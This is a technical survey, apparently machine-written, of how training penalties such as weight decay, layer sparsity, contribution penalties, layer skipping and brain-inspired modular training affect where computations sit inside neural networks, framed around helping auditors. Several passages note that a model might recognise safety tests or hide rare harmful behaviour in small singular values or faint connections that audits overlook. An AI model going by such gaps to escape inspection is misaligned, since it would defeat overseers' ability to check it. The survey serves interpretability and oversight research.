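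The fading remainder is also a plausible reason for Bali and colleagues' result. It includes the random starting weights, which are the most direct difference between two seeds. Weight decay erases them, but they would otherwise persist in every direction where the training data produce no gradient. The gradients still depend on where training began, so erasing the starting weights cannot make two networks the same.

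*Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias* (Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues, 2024) connects the rank of weight matrices to how classifiers group their inputs. When training with weight decay converges, each weight matrix is proportional to the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to that matrix. If an earlier layer maps all the examples onto K points, the gradient has rank at most K, so the matrix does too. If the examples form K tight groups instead, the matrix's distance from the nearest rank-K matrix is at most a constant times the variation within groups, divided by the weight decay strength λ.

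Zangrando and colleagues also prove that perfect grouping by class is optimal, under conditions that include leaving the first layer unpenalised. In their tests, networks trained on ten classes ended with matrices of rank close to ten. These were small fully connected networks, one trained on 200 images of handwritten digits, and they leave attention layers to future work. For a language model, the classes would be the possible next tokens. There are tens of thousands of those, more than the width of most of the model's matrices, so grouping by class would not limit the rank of those matrices.

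The most extreme conclusion is in *Towards Better Generalization* (Chen, Yi and Yang, 2024), which proves that the first weight matrix of a two-layer ReLU network is close to rank one if the gradient, including the decay term, is nearly zero on every possible batch. If the gradient is exactly zero on every batch, swapping one example for another cannot change it, so every example must have the same loss gradient. But the rows of each example's loss gradient are multiples of its input vector. Unless all the inputs are parallel, the loss gradients can be equal only if they are zero, and then the decay term must be zero too, which means the weight matrix is zero. The approximate version is informative only when the remaining gradients are tiny compared with the decay term, which raises the same difficulty. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about networks that have learned something useful.

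### Bottlenecks in deep networks

In a deep fully connected network, every layer has to pass on the information that later layers use. Carrying k independent numbers through a layer adds about k to the sum of squared weights, even if the layer does nothing else. This sum is smallest when the first layers compress the input to as few numbers as possible, the middle layers carry those numbers unchanged, and the last layers expand them.

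Jacot defines the *representation cost* of a function as the smallest sum of squared weights with which a network of a given depth can compute it. The function's *bottleneck rank* is the smallest k for which it can be split into two steps with only k numbers passed between them. As depth increases, the representation cost per layer approaches a limit that is at most the bottleneck rank and at least the number of independent directions in which small changes to the input can move the output. Jacot proves these bounds for sufficiently wide, fully connected networks with ReLU-like units, and conjectures that the limit equals the bottleneck rank.

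Too much depth can make a network learn a function whose rank is too low. A network can fit any finite training set through a single number, by placing the examples at different points on a line and mapping each point to its answer. In extremely deep networks, this solution has the smallest weight decay penalty, even when the true function needs more dimensions. More training data raises the penalty for this solution, which leaves a range of depths where the network can recover the true rank.

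Jacot (2023), in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, proves that in networks that minimise the cost, almost every weight matrix has k singular values close to 1, and the others shrink towards zero in proportion to 1/√L. Jacot also trained networks of different depths on artificial data with a true rank of 2. Deeper networks settled at lower ranks, and beyond 25 layers training failed and all the weights went to zero.

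This is the closest weight decay comes to fixing where a network computes. An auditor of such a network would expect most of the computation near the input and output, and little in the middle. But weight decay does not determine what the middle layers contain. Jacot treats their representations as equivalent up to rotation, and gives an example in which minimising the penalty does not make them converge as depth grows. The proof that they converge also requires a large learning rate.

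The argument also transfers poorly to transformers. In a residual network such as a transformer, the stream carries information past a block even if all the block's weights are zero, so it does this without adding to the weight penalty. *Hamiltonian Mechanics of Feature Learning* (Jacot and Kaiser, 2024) studies the Leaky ResNet, a design that moves from a residual network to a fully connected one as a setting called effective depth increases. It finds that minimising the weights involves two competing terms. One favours small changes from layer to layer, which spreads the computation across layers, and the other favours low-dimensional representations. When the effective depth is large, the second term dominates, and the representation drops quickly to a few dimensions, changes slowly through the middle layers and expands quickly at the end. When the effective depth is small, the theory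 gives less reason to expect this bottleneck.

### Choosing an algorithm for modular addition

Weight decay can also affect which algorithm a network learns. The best-known case is *grokking*, in which a network soon fits its training examples but gets new ones right only after much longer training. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) reproduced grokking in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition and in a 12-layer network that classifies handwritten digits. In both networks, the error on new examples fell just as the weight matrices became low-rank, and neither change occurred without enough weight decay.

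A natural explanation is that the network first memorises the sums it has seen, which requires a large total of squared weights. Weight decay then keeps shrinking the weights after the training error has reached zero, until a general method with a smaller total replaces the stored answers. However, weight decay is not always necessary. When Yunis trained a network on 90% of all possible sums without it, the network still learned the general rule, and the rank fell as it learned. Weight decay seems to matter most when there are too few training data to rule out memorisation.

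This is more useful to an auditor than balanced scales, but the network could still use any of several general methods. The clock and pizza solutions both place numbers on circles, and a circle takes up only two dimensions, so low rank does not distinguish between them.

Weight decay also cannot determine how the numbers are arranged on those circles. Suppose we relabel each number on a 12-hour clock by multiplying it by 5, so that 1 becomes 5 and 2 becomes 10. Addition still works, because 5a + 5b = 5(a + b). If we move each number's input and output weights to its new label, the new network answers the full set of sums equally well and has the same sum of squared weights. But the numbers on its circles are in a different order, so two seeds can produce different arrangements with the same weight penalty.

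### What AdamW and normalisation change

Language models rarely use plain gradient descent. Han and colleagues give the two steps of AdamW, the usual optimizer:

- θ′ = θ − γ × m / (√v + ε)
- new θ = θ′ − γλθ

Here θ is a weight, γ the learning rate, m a running average of the weight's gradient, v a running average of the squared gradient, and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero. The first step uses only the prediction loss, and the second shrinks the weight. AdamW does not divide the decay by √v, so it does not in general minimise prediction loss plus a fixed penalty on squared weights.

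AdamW breaks the derivation of balancedness. The terms containing g cancelled because each weight's gradient was proportional to the other weight, but AdamW rescales the two gradients separately. Kobayashi and colleagues derive the same resting points for AdamW only under simplifying assumptions. However, they found that the imbalance between paired attention matrices still disappeared in a small transformer trained with AdamW, and that it disappeared faster with stronger decay. They also found that the released weights of Llama 2 7B are close to balanced.

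Theories of deep linear networks often assume that whole layers are balanced, with the main output directions of one layer matching the main input directions of the next. Yunis checked this in four kinds of network, for images, speech and text, and found only weak alignment, except between the transformer's query and key matrices, which have no nonlinearity between them. Rank still fell during training in all four, and fell further with stronger decay, so the trend is more general than the theories that predict it.

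Normalisation causes a more basic problem. If a network rescales a layer's output to a standard size, doubling or halving the layer's weights doesn't change the result. Weight decay can then reduce the penalty indefinitely without simplifying the computation. A transformer normalises before each block, so halving the token representations and every block's contribution together leaves its output practically unchanged. The required contribution of 8 in the block-splitting calculation is therefore meaningful only relative to the size of the rest of the stream. In such a network, weight decay may mostly change how far each training step moves the weights relative to their size. Han and colleagues likewise describe its main role in modern pretraining as keeping optimisation stable.

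### What low rank gives an auditor

Low rank reduces how much an auditor has to examine. Suppose a model's residual stream has 4,096 coordinates and each head has 128 query dimensions. Each head's query–key product then has at most 128 nonzero singular values. If stronger decay halves this number, the auditor has 64 pairs of directions to interpret for each head. Yunis also found that removing the smaller half of the singular values from almost every matrix left the loss close to the full model's. Yunis suggested that the top directions might help interpret networks.

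These directions are unlabeled, and they need not correspond to single features. Singular vectors are always at right angles to each other, but features in superposition usually are not. For example, if a matrix passes on the features "this request is dangerous" and "this prompt looks like a test" with equal strength, and their directions are 60 degrees apart, the top singular vector is the sum of the two directions, with a singular value of 1.5, and the second is their difference, with a value of 0.5. An auditor who inspects only the top direction sees a blend of two features that an audit needs to tell apart.

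There is some evidence that weight decay makes information easier to find with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. Han and colleagues trained probes to recognise the sentiment or topic of a text, and found that they were generally more accurate at every layer in models trained with stronger decay. This might help an auditor who already knows what to look for, although sentiment and topic are much easier to detect than a hidden motive. A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information.

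Focusing on the largest singular values is also risky when the behaviour is rare. Yunis measured how removing the small ones changes average loss, and a response that occurs once in a million prompts hardly affects an average. In Kobayashi and colleagues' linear example, weight decay deletes the patterns that contribute least to the data as a whole. If a rare harmful behaviour survives training, it may depend on directions with small singular values, which an auditor who examines only the largest would skip.

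## Theory and simulation: layer sparsity

Weight decay does not favour any particular layer, but other penalties act on whole layers. Hebiri and Lederer (2020), in *Layer Sparsity in Neural Networks*, proposed one for fully connected ReLU networks. It is meant to produce *layer sparsity*, where some layers are redundant and can be merged or removed. An auditor would then have fewer layers to search, but each computation could still be in any of them.

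### Three kinds of sparsity

Hebiri and Lederer distinguish three kinds of sparsity and give a penalty for each. In the formulas below, j numbers the layers and rⱼ sets how strongly the penalty acts on layer j.

- *Connection sparsity* means that few individual weights are nonzero. The penalty is Σⱼ rⱼ × (the sum of |w| over all weights in layer j).
- *Node sparsity* means that few neurons are in use. The penalty is Σⱼ rⱼ × (the sum over neurons of √(the sum of w² over that neuron's weights)).
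- *Layer sparsity* has the penalty Σⱼ rⱼ × √(the sum of min(w, 0)² over all weights in layer j).

The term min(w, 0) equals w for a negative weight and zero for a positive one, so the layer penalty ignores positive weights, however large they are. Two small layers that differ only in the signs of their weights show the effect, with rⱼ = 1:

| Weights of the layer | Connection penalty | Node penalty | Layer penalty |
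|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −4) and (−4, 3) | 14 | 10 | about 5.7 |
| (3, 4) and (4, 3) | 14 | 10 | 0 |

The square root covers a whole layer, so negative weights add less to the penalty when they are in the same layer. Weights of −3 and −4 add 5 if they share a layer and 7 if they are in different layers. The penalty therefore tends to remove all the negative weights from some layers instead of a few from every layer.

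### Which layers can be merged

ReLU changes only negative values. Every hidden layer after the first takes its inputs from a ReLU, so they are never negative. If the layer's weights are also non-negative, its results are too, and the ReLU that follows leaves them unchanged. The layer is then just a matrix multiplication, which can be merged into a neighbouring layer.

Theorem 1 of the paper picks the wrong neighbour, and it fails as printed. It merges a non-negative matrix Vʲ with Vʲ⁺¹, the matrix applied just before it. Take Vʲ = (1, 1), Vʲ⁺¹ = (1, −1)ᵀ and the input z = 1:

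- In the original network, Vʲ⁺¹ turns 1 into (1, −1), ReLU turns that into (1, 0), and Vʲ adds the two values to give 1.
- In the merged network, the product VʲVʲ⁺¹ is 1 − 1 = 0, so the output is 0.

The ReLU between these two matrices changed −1 to 0, so removing it changes the function.

The merge that does work is with the matrix applied *after* the non-negative one. Let h be the non-negative inputs to a layer, W its non-negative weights and U the next matrix. Then ReLU(Wh) = Wh, and so

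U × ReLU(Wh) = (UW)h.

In the example, h is (1, 0) and W is (1, 1). If the next weight is 3, the original network gives 3 × 1 = 3, and the merged weights (3, 3) applied to (1, 0) also give 3. Biases do not prevent the merge as long as those in the non-negative layer are also non-negative. The mistake therefore affects how to shorten the network after training, but the reason for penalising negative weights still holds.

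### The simulation

Hebiri and Lederer tested the penalty on simulated data, with 100 training samples and networks of 10 or 25 hidden layers. They ran each setting 30 times and reported the median error and the median number of active layers, meaning layers that still had negative weights. They also tested *refitting*, which retrains a network with only the layers the penalty left active.

The penalty helped when the data came from a layer-sparse network, but otherwise it could increase the error considerably. For example, at a sparsity level of 0.9, the median error was 0.203 without the penalty and 0.907 with it. Refitting lowered the error to 0.364, still almost 80% higher than without the penalty.

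Refitting recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy, which suggests that much of the damage came from the penalty distorting the weights and the rest from removing layers that the task needed. Removing needed layers is a serious risk because a developer usually doesn't know in advance how many a task needs. The experiment is also too small to predict what would happen in a language model, which has far more training data and a different kind of layer.

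### Fewer layers and fixed placement

Emptying layers is a different goal from giving each computation a layer of its own. Suppose a task needs two nonlinear steps, one after the other, and the network has ten equally penalised layers of the same width, all with non-negative inputs. Two layers can do the steps while the other eight pass their inputs on unchanged, using a weight of 1 from each neuron to its counterpart in the next layer and 0 elsewhere. None of these weights is negative, so the eight layers add nothing to the penalty. There are 45 ways to choose the two layers that do the steps, and all have the same penalty.

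Merging the idle layers turns all 45 networks into the same two-layer network, so the penalty and merging together give canonical placement in this simple case. Raising rⱼ for later layers would also break the tie during training, because the penalty would then be lowest with both steps at the start.

The method stops helping when a model performs many computations at once, as real models do. If a model refuses dangerous requests and also recognises safety tests, both computations could share one remaining layer, or each could be spread over several. The penalty depends on the signs and sizes of the weights and has no term that separates one computation from another. The auditor would still have to search the remaining layers, using explanation tools that sometimes give the wrong depth for a computation.

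### How ordinary transformers use their depth

The ReLU merge does not carry over directly to language models. Many use smoother activation functions that change positive values too. SiLU, for example, turns 1 into about 0.73. Transformers also have a residual stream, so an idle layer is one that adds nothing to the stream.

Ordinary training already produces layers that come fairly close to this. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 12 to 32 layers. They then replaced each layer with its best linear approximation and counted the layer as effective if the loss rose by more than 10%. All 12 layers of the shallowest model were effective, but only 18 of the 32 layers in the deepest model were. The paper attributes this difference to the growth of the residual stream, which makes each later layer's contribution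 relatively small. A layer that fails this test may still apply a useful linear transformation.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) examined Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on maths problems. The layers' contributions, relative to the size of the residual stream, dropped sharply about halfway through the model and rose again only in the last few layers. Skipping a layer in the second half while the model processed the earlier part of a text barely changed its computations on the later part. But these layers mattered about as much as early ones for predicting the next token, because they refine that prediction. An auditor could not ignore them, since whether the model refuses or complies with a request also depends on the next token.

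The same study has a more useful result for locating computations. The team trained linear maps to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so a layer halfway through the small model best matches one halfway through the large model. An auditor could use relative depth as a starting point for searching a new model, without a special training penalty. But the match is between whole layers, so it does not show that a particular circuit is at the same relative depth in both models.

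Llama did not use more of its later layers for harder maths problems or for questions that require more steps. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise found that the share of layers in effective use stays about the same across model sizes and levels of difficulty, and that training models to reason at length does not raise it. However, Csordás and colleagues found that small models trained from scratch on maths used more depth for longer calculations. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports a partial effect in GPT-2 and Pythia models fine-tuned on a relational reasoning task. These models started to combine information in earlier layers but did not reach plausible answers sooner on easier problems.

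*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) argues that most middle layers make similar estimates with different errors, which partly cancel when the residual stream adds them up. In Pythia-410m, the middle layers changed the representation of 99.6% of tokens by similar small amounts, and in deeper Pythia models each change was smaller. Across about 200 training runs of another model family, the part of the loss that depends on depth fell roughly in proportion to 1/depth. If the layers do average in this way, that is discouraging for auditors, because many computations have no single layer to find, and ablating one layer would mostly make the result a little noisier. The evidence for averaging comes partly from small artificial networks, and the first and last layers behave differently.

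Training can change how a model uses its layers. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that models which gain layers during training use their later layers more than models trained at full depth from the start. Muhtar and colleagues found a similar effect from moderate weight decay:

| Weight decay | Perplexity (lower is better) | Effective layers | Average change in loss when two layers swap places |
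|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.63 | 75% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 14.83 | 81% | 52% |
| 1.0 | 15.55 | 69% | 50% |

At a decay of 0.1, more layers were effective than without decay, so layer sparsity fell. This may be an improvement for an auditor, because the layers also became harder to swap, which suggests that they had more distinct roles. However, swapping layers within one model does not show that the same layers would have the same roles in a model trained from another random seed.

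### Penalties on what each layer adds

A more direct approach for residual networks is to penalise the size of each layer's contribution. *Optimal Depth of Neural Networks* (Qi, 2025) adds the term λ × Σ wₗ‖fₗ‖² to the training loss, where fₗ is what layer l adds to the residual stream and the squared norm is averaged over inputs. The coefficient wₗ grows with depth, so the penalty falls mainly on later layers.

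This breaks the tie between layers, but the square works against concentrating a computation in one of them. As an illustration, suppose that two layers can supply the same signal, that their contributions must add up to 8, and that the coefficients are 1 and 3:

| Contributions of the two layers | Penalty on squared size | Penalty on plain size |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 0 | 64 | 8 |
| 6 and 2 | 36 + 3 × 4 = 48 | 6 + 3 × 2 = 12 |

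With the squared penalty, the best solution splits the work 6 to 2. A penalty on the plain size would put all of it in the first layer. Someone designing a penalty for auditors would therefore probably want the plain size, provided the layers are interchangeable for the task.

Qi reports that the penalty made contributions shrink steadily with depth in ResNet-50, an image classifier, and that accuracy rose from 69.8% to 72.2%. This is weak evidence about how the penalty affects accuracy. Both figures are below the roughly 76% that ResNet-50 usually reaches with standard training. It is unclear how Qi obtained the results, which a note below them attributes to a "final corrected simulation". The penalised model also had extra classifiers at intermediate layers, which may account for some of the gain.

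A penalty can also do the opposite and spread contributions evenly across layers. In *One Model, Many Depths*, Rout, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) penalise the squared difference between each layer's contribution and the average. If four layers must supply a total of 8, the penalty is 0 when each supplies 2, and 48 when one layer supplies everything. They do this so that users can drop the last layers of a trained model and repeat the contribution of the last remaining layer in their place.

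The penalty strongly affected the models' internals. In a 12-layer weather model, the cosine similarity between successive contributions (1 means the same direction) rose from 0.15–0.55 to at least 0.82. In a model that sharpens images of handwritten digits, dropping one layer lowered image quality by 2.9 decibels without the penalty and by only 0.1 with a very strong one. That penalty also reduced the full model's quality from 17.5 to 16.4 decibels. In a classifier of satellite images, a much weaker penalty lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 84.3%.

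These models have at most about 130 million parameters, and none is a language model. The results still show that a training penalty can largely determine how work is distributed across layers. An equal distribution like this one would make an auditor's task harder, because the computation would not be located in any particular layer.

### Learned layer skipping

*Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers* (Lawson and Aitchison, 2025) describes another method, which trains the model to choose which layers to use for each token. Each layer in the first half of the network gives each token a score of zero or more. Once a token's total reaches 1, it skips a block of layers centred on the middle of the network. In a 12-layer model with layers numbered from 0, a token that reaches 1 at layer 3 skips layers 3 to 8. Other tokens cannot take information from the token in those layers.

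A penalty on the average openness of the gates at each layer controls how often the models skip layers. Its strength rises whenever that average is above a target. The models hardly skipped any layers without the penalty. Adding it increased skipping, but the models predicted text no better than ordinary models with fewer layers and the same estimated compute.

Gates are useful to an auditor because they record exactly which layers each token skipped. If a token skipped layers 3 to 8, nothing in those layers processed it, so the auditor can rule them out for that token. The design also fixes where the skipped layers are, since they are always in the middle of the network. But a behaviour may involve many tokens that skip different layers, and the gates don't show how the remaining layers divide the computation.

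None of the studies of depth use, layer skipping or contribution penalties measured whether a model became easier to interpret. Lawson and Aitchison drew on interpretability research for their design but evaluated prediction loss and compute. Rout and colleagues measured image quality, accuracy and speed, and Muhtar and colleagues measured loss, accuracy and the effectiveness of layers. *vSkipper* (2026) reviews several kinds of layer skipping and aims to make them faster in deployed language models. Any benefit to auditors is therefore still inferred from how the methods work.

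As with small singular values, that inference is weakest for rare behaviour, because Qi's penalty and the test by Muhtar and colleagues both average over many inputs. Csordás and colleagues instead recorded the largest effect across prompts, but mostly used only ten maths problems. The corrected ReLU merge leaves the output unchanged for every possible input, so it avoids this problem, but it applies only to much simpler networks.

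## Small-network experiments: brain-inspired modular training

*Brain-inspired modular training* (BIMT) can influence the order of neurons within a layer, unlike weight decay and layer penalties. Liu and colleagues introduced the method in *Seeing is Believing*. It assigns every neuron a position in space and adds a penalty for the length of each connection, so that strongly connected neurons end up close together. They hoped that people would then be able to see a network's *modules* in a diagram. Modules are groups of neurons with many connections to each other and few to the rest of the network.

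### Wiring costs in biology

The idea comes from brains, where longer nerve fibres take up more space, use more energy and delay signals. In simulations, Jacobs and Jordan (1992, *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections*) found that favouring short connections during learning tended to make networks split tasks into subtasks. A later study with other learning algorithms did not reproduce the result.

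Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, used simulated evolution to test whether a wiring cost makes networks more modular. Each network received eight pixels and had to decide whether both the left and the right half showed certain patterns. In 50 runs, only accuracy determined which networks reproduced. In another 50, short wiring also counted. The modularity score measures how far the connections inside modules exceed what chance would produce. After 25,000 generations, its median was 0.18 without the wiring cost and 0.42 with it. The networks with the wiring cost were also slightly more accurate.

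The left and right pixels fed into different modules in 56% of the runs with the wiring cost and in none of the runs without it. The other 44% of runs with the cost did not produce this division, even though the task has two obvious halves. Clune and colleagues got similar results when they counted connections instead of measuring their length, so modules can form without any geometry. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016) later found in *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy* that a connection cost makes evolved networks hierarchical as well as modular.

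### The cost of a connection

In its simplest form, BIMT places each layer's neurons at equal intervals along a horizontal line of width A, with a vertical gap y between layers. The length of a connection is the horizontal distance between its two neurons plus y. Training then minimises

prediction loss + λ × (sum of length × |weight| over all connections + y × sum of |bias|).

If A is zero, all connections have the same length and the cost is an ordinary L1 penalty. An L1 penalty pulls each weight towards zero at a rate that doesn't depend on the weight's size. In BIMT, that rate is λ times the connection's length. With λ = 0.01 and y = 0.1, the rate is 0.001 for a vertical connection and 0.016 for one that also spans a horizontal distance of 1.5. To stay nonzero, the long connection has to reduce the prediction loss 16 times as much per unit of weight as the vertical one.

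The strength λ changes during training. For mathematical formulas, Liu and colleagues used 0.001 for 5,000 steps, 0.01 for the next 10,000 and 0.001 for the last 5,000. Presumably, the network learns the task in the first phase, loses connections in the stronger middle phase, and recovers some accuracy with the remaining weights in the last. For modular addition the values were 100 times higher, and for handwritten digits λ rose in four stages from 0.001 to 0.3. A developer would therefore have to tune the schedule for each task.

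### Swapping neurons

Gradient descent changes weights in small steps, which makes it hard to move a whole neuron to a better position. BIMT therefore also swaps neurons, usually every 200 training steps:

1. It gives each neuron an importance score, the sum of the absolute values of its incoming and outgoing weights.
2. It selects the highest-scoring neurons in each layer (6 or 30, depending on the task).
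3. For each of these, it tries a swap with every other neuron in the layer, and makes the swap that lowers the wiring cost most, if any does.

A neuron's weights and bias move with it, so the network's function stays the same.

Suppose neuron P is at horizontal position 1.5 and has a connection of weight 1 to neuron Q, at position 0 in the next layer. With a vertical gap of 0.1 between the layers, this connection adds 1 × (1.5 + 0.1) = 1.6 to the penalty. If Q swaps places with an idle neuron at position 1.5, the connection's penalty falls to 0.1.

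Q's outgoing connections also change length, which can block a useful swap. Suppose Q has a connection of weight 2 to neuron R in the layer after it, and other connections hold P in place:

| Position of Q | Position of R | Cost of P–Q | Cost of Q–R | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

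Moving both neurons would cut the total from 1.8 to 0.3, but moving either one alone raises it, so BIMT makes neither swap and the network stays stuck in a local minimum. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that swapping within one layer at a time cannot solve such problems.

### What BIMT fixes and what it leaves free

BIMT removes most of the freedom to reorder neurons, because most reorderings make some connections longer. The L1 part of its penalty also removes the freedom to rotate axes. In modular addition, for example, earlier researchers had to search for the right axes before they could see the numbers arranged in circles, but in the BIMT network the circles lined up with individual neurons.

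The penalty still leaves some freedom in where neurons sit. If all layers have the same width, reversing the order of neurons in every layer gives a mirror image with the same wiring penalty. If there are idle neurons at the edges, the working neurons can all shift sideways together without raising the penalty. An auditor could correct for both by aligning two networks before comparing them.

The choice of layer is a bigger problem. The gap between neighbouring layers is the same throughout the network, so in a model with a residual stream the wiring cost generally doesn't favour putting a computation in layer 5 over layer 20. The wiring cost also leaves the choice of algorithm partly open. For example, relabelling the numbers on a modular addition network's circles, as in the clock example, doesn't change the cost if the output neurons can swap places too.

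### What the trained networks looked like

The original experiments used networks small enough to draw in full, and each experiment took at most two hours on a laptop processor. In one, a network with four inputs learned to compute x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³, and BIMT split it into two separate parts, one for each formula. In another, the network learned to compute √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), and one of its layers ended up with a single active neuron, which closely tracked the quantity under the square root. Liu and colleagues knew the right decomposition in advance in both cases, so these were good tests of the method but easier than an audit.

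For addition modulo 59, the network formed three modules. Two arranged the numbers in circles, and the third arranged them in a three-dimensional bow-tie. Removing one module lowered accuracy from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the module. This steep drop suggests that each module leaves several answers open and that the network needs all three to choose between them. Liu and colleagues compare the modules to majority voting that corrects errors, but if three voters are each usually right, any two of them should still mostly give the right answer.

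Another task used the permutation group S₄, the 24 ways to reorder four objects. The network had to predict the result of applying one reordering after another. BIMT left nine active neurons in the input representation. Nine is also the number of entries in the 3 × 3 matrices that can represent these reorderings, and Liu and colleagues took the match as support for an earlier theory of how networks learn such tasks.

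Their appendix weakens this conclusion. The best linear map they found from the matrices to the learned representation left 56% of the representation's squared size unexplained. The representation was also sparser than all three versions of the matrices they compared it with. The penalty may therefore have produced a representation that ordinary networks wouldn't use, in which case studying BIMT networks would teach auditors less about ordinary models.

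Liu and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. Given one example of a number and its product with a hidden multiplier, the model had to multiply a new number by the same multiplier. The diagram made the active neurons easy to find, but they encoded the multiplier only in pairs and in a nonlinear form. An auditor would still have had to work out how to decode it.

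Another weakness of the diagrams is that they draw every connection with a thickness proportional to its weight, so small weights are too thin to see. Like small singular values, these weights could matter for a rare behaviour.

### Accuracy, and the part played by each ingredient

Liu and colleagues describe the cost in performance as absent or modest. The published version gives averages over five seeds:

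| Task | No penalty | L1 penalty | BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent formulas (loss) | 0.0052 | 0.0079 | 0.0074 |
| Three sums of shared squares (loss) | 0.000011 | 0.000012 | 0.000080 |
| Square-root formula (loss) | 0.00012 | 0.00018 | 0.0013 |
| Hidden multiplier, transformer (loss) | 0.000078 | 0.000072 | 0.00018 |
| Handwritten digits (accuracy) | 98.5% | 98.4% | 98.2% |

All three methods reached 100% accuracy on modular addition, S₄ and a simple classification task. In the preprint, BIMT reached 98.0% on handwritten digits, with a third more errors than without a penalty.

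"Modest" understates the square-root result, where the loss rose more than tenfold. But the typical error only went from about 0.01 to 0.04, on outputs of up to 2.8, so the network still fitted the formula fairly well. The L1 penalty raised the loss by only half. Swaps don't change a network's outputs, so most of the extra loss probably came from the distance weighting, unless the L1 penalty was weaker overall.

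The same version reports modularity scores:

| Task | No penalty | L1 penalty | BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| S₄ | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

BIMT scored highest on every task, but for modular addition the L1 penalty alone produced about 70% of the increase. Distance weighting and swaps mattered much more for handwritten digits than for modular addition.

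Liu and colleagues compared BIMT's components separately on one small regression task. They judged that distance weighting and swaps together gave the clearest diagram. For pruning, which removes the smallest weights after training, an L1 penalty with distance weighting did as well as full BIMT.

### The same task from different seeds

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues tested how much the networks for modular addition vary between seeds. They started from one set of random weights and added noise with a standard deviation as small as 0.000001. The modules mostly stayed in the same positions, but the connections from the second layer to the output changed considerably. Liu and colleagues suspect that training has many branching points, where a tiny difference leads to a different solution.

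With entirely different seeds, the networks varied more. Most had an odd number of modules, and many contained a repeated pattern in which three neurons in one layer feed one neuron in the next. Liu and colleagues compared the diagrams by eye and did not measure how similar they were. They also did not measure whether networks trained without BIMT varied more.

This is the paper's most relevant evidence for auditors, and it is discouraging. BIMT seems to produce networks with a recognisable style, but it doesn't seem to fix where each computation goes. If even the number of modules changes with the seed, auditors can't assume that a report on one network's modules applies to another network. Liu and colleagues list this sensitivity as one of their two main concerns, and they call for a theory of which networks count as equivalent, so that researchers can tell whether a change in the diagram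 is superficial.

### Automated circuit search on handwritten digits

*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tested whether BIMT helps an automated search for circuits. Nainani trained five networks to classify handwritten digits: one without a penalty, one with L1 alone, one with L1 and distance weighting, one with L1 and swaps, and one with full BIMT. The search looked for circuits that detect circles or straight lines. For circles, it copied activations from the network's run on an 8 into its run on a 3, one neuron at a time, and kept the neurons that brought the output closest to the output for the 8.

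The main score is the gap between the circuit's output and the full network's output, so lower is better. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| Training | Gap, circles | Gap, lines | Connections in circle circuit | Search time, circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 13.7% | 95.4 s |
| L1 | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 4.5% | 94.3 s |
| L1 and swaps | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 3.7% | 94.8 s |
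| L1 and distance | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 1.8% | 94.3 s |
| BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 1.4% | 93.8 s |

Most of the improvement over the unpenalised network in the table comes from the L1 penalty, and for straight lines L1 alone did about as well as BIMT. BIMT's clearest advantage over L1 is a smaller circuit. These results support a weaker conclusion than Nainani's, which is that BIMT significantly improves both the quality and the efficiency of circuit discovery.

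The speed advantage is too small to matter. BIMT cut the search time for circles by less than 2% compared with no penalty. The BIMT network took 1.7% longer than the L1 network to classify 500,000 images, although networks of the same size should take the same time regardless of how they were trained. Differences of this size may therefore come from the computer rather than the networks.

The design has deeper problems. Nainani trained one network per method and calculated the confidence intervals by resampling images, so the intervals do not cover differences between seeds, which are large in BIMT. The gap is also an absolute number, so L1 penalties, which shrink weights, may reduce it by shrinking all of a network's outputs, even if the circuit is no better. Finally, nobody checked that the networks detect circles. A circuit that distinguishes a 3 from an 8 might instead respond to the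 two short strokes that close the loops.

Training took longer, mostly because of the swaps, and methods with swaps needed almost 1.5 times as much memory.

### What distance adds to sparsity

If an L1 penalty already produces modules, distance weighting has to add something else. The clearest evidence of what it adds comes from *Growing Brains*, in which Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks on 20 simple tasks modelled on animal experiments. Each network had 400 hidden neurons arranged on a 20 × 20 grid. The researchers then grouped the neurons by the tasks in which they were active.

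BIMT placed neurons from the same group near each other, and the roughly 100 important neurons gathered in the middle of the grid. To test the clustering, the team shuffled the positions of the important neurons 10,000 times. The BIMT network was clearly more clustered than its shuffled versions, while networks trained with L1 or with no penalty were not. The result held for a harder set of 84 tasks and for neurons arranged in a line.

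BIMT achieved this without losing accuracy. It gave a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity than L1 on the grid, and a similar one in the other two experiments.

Sparsity therefore helps divide the work, and distance weighting brings the neurons for each part together. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) supports sparsity's role, reporting that without a sparsity penalty, the weights needed for each task rule were comparatively numerous and spread out.

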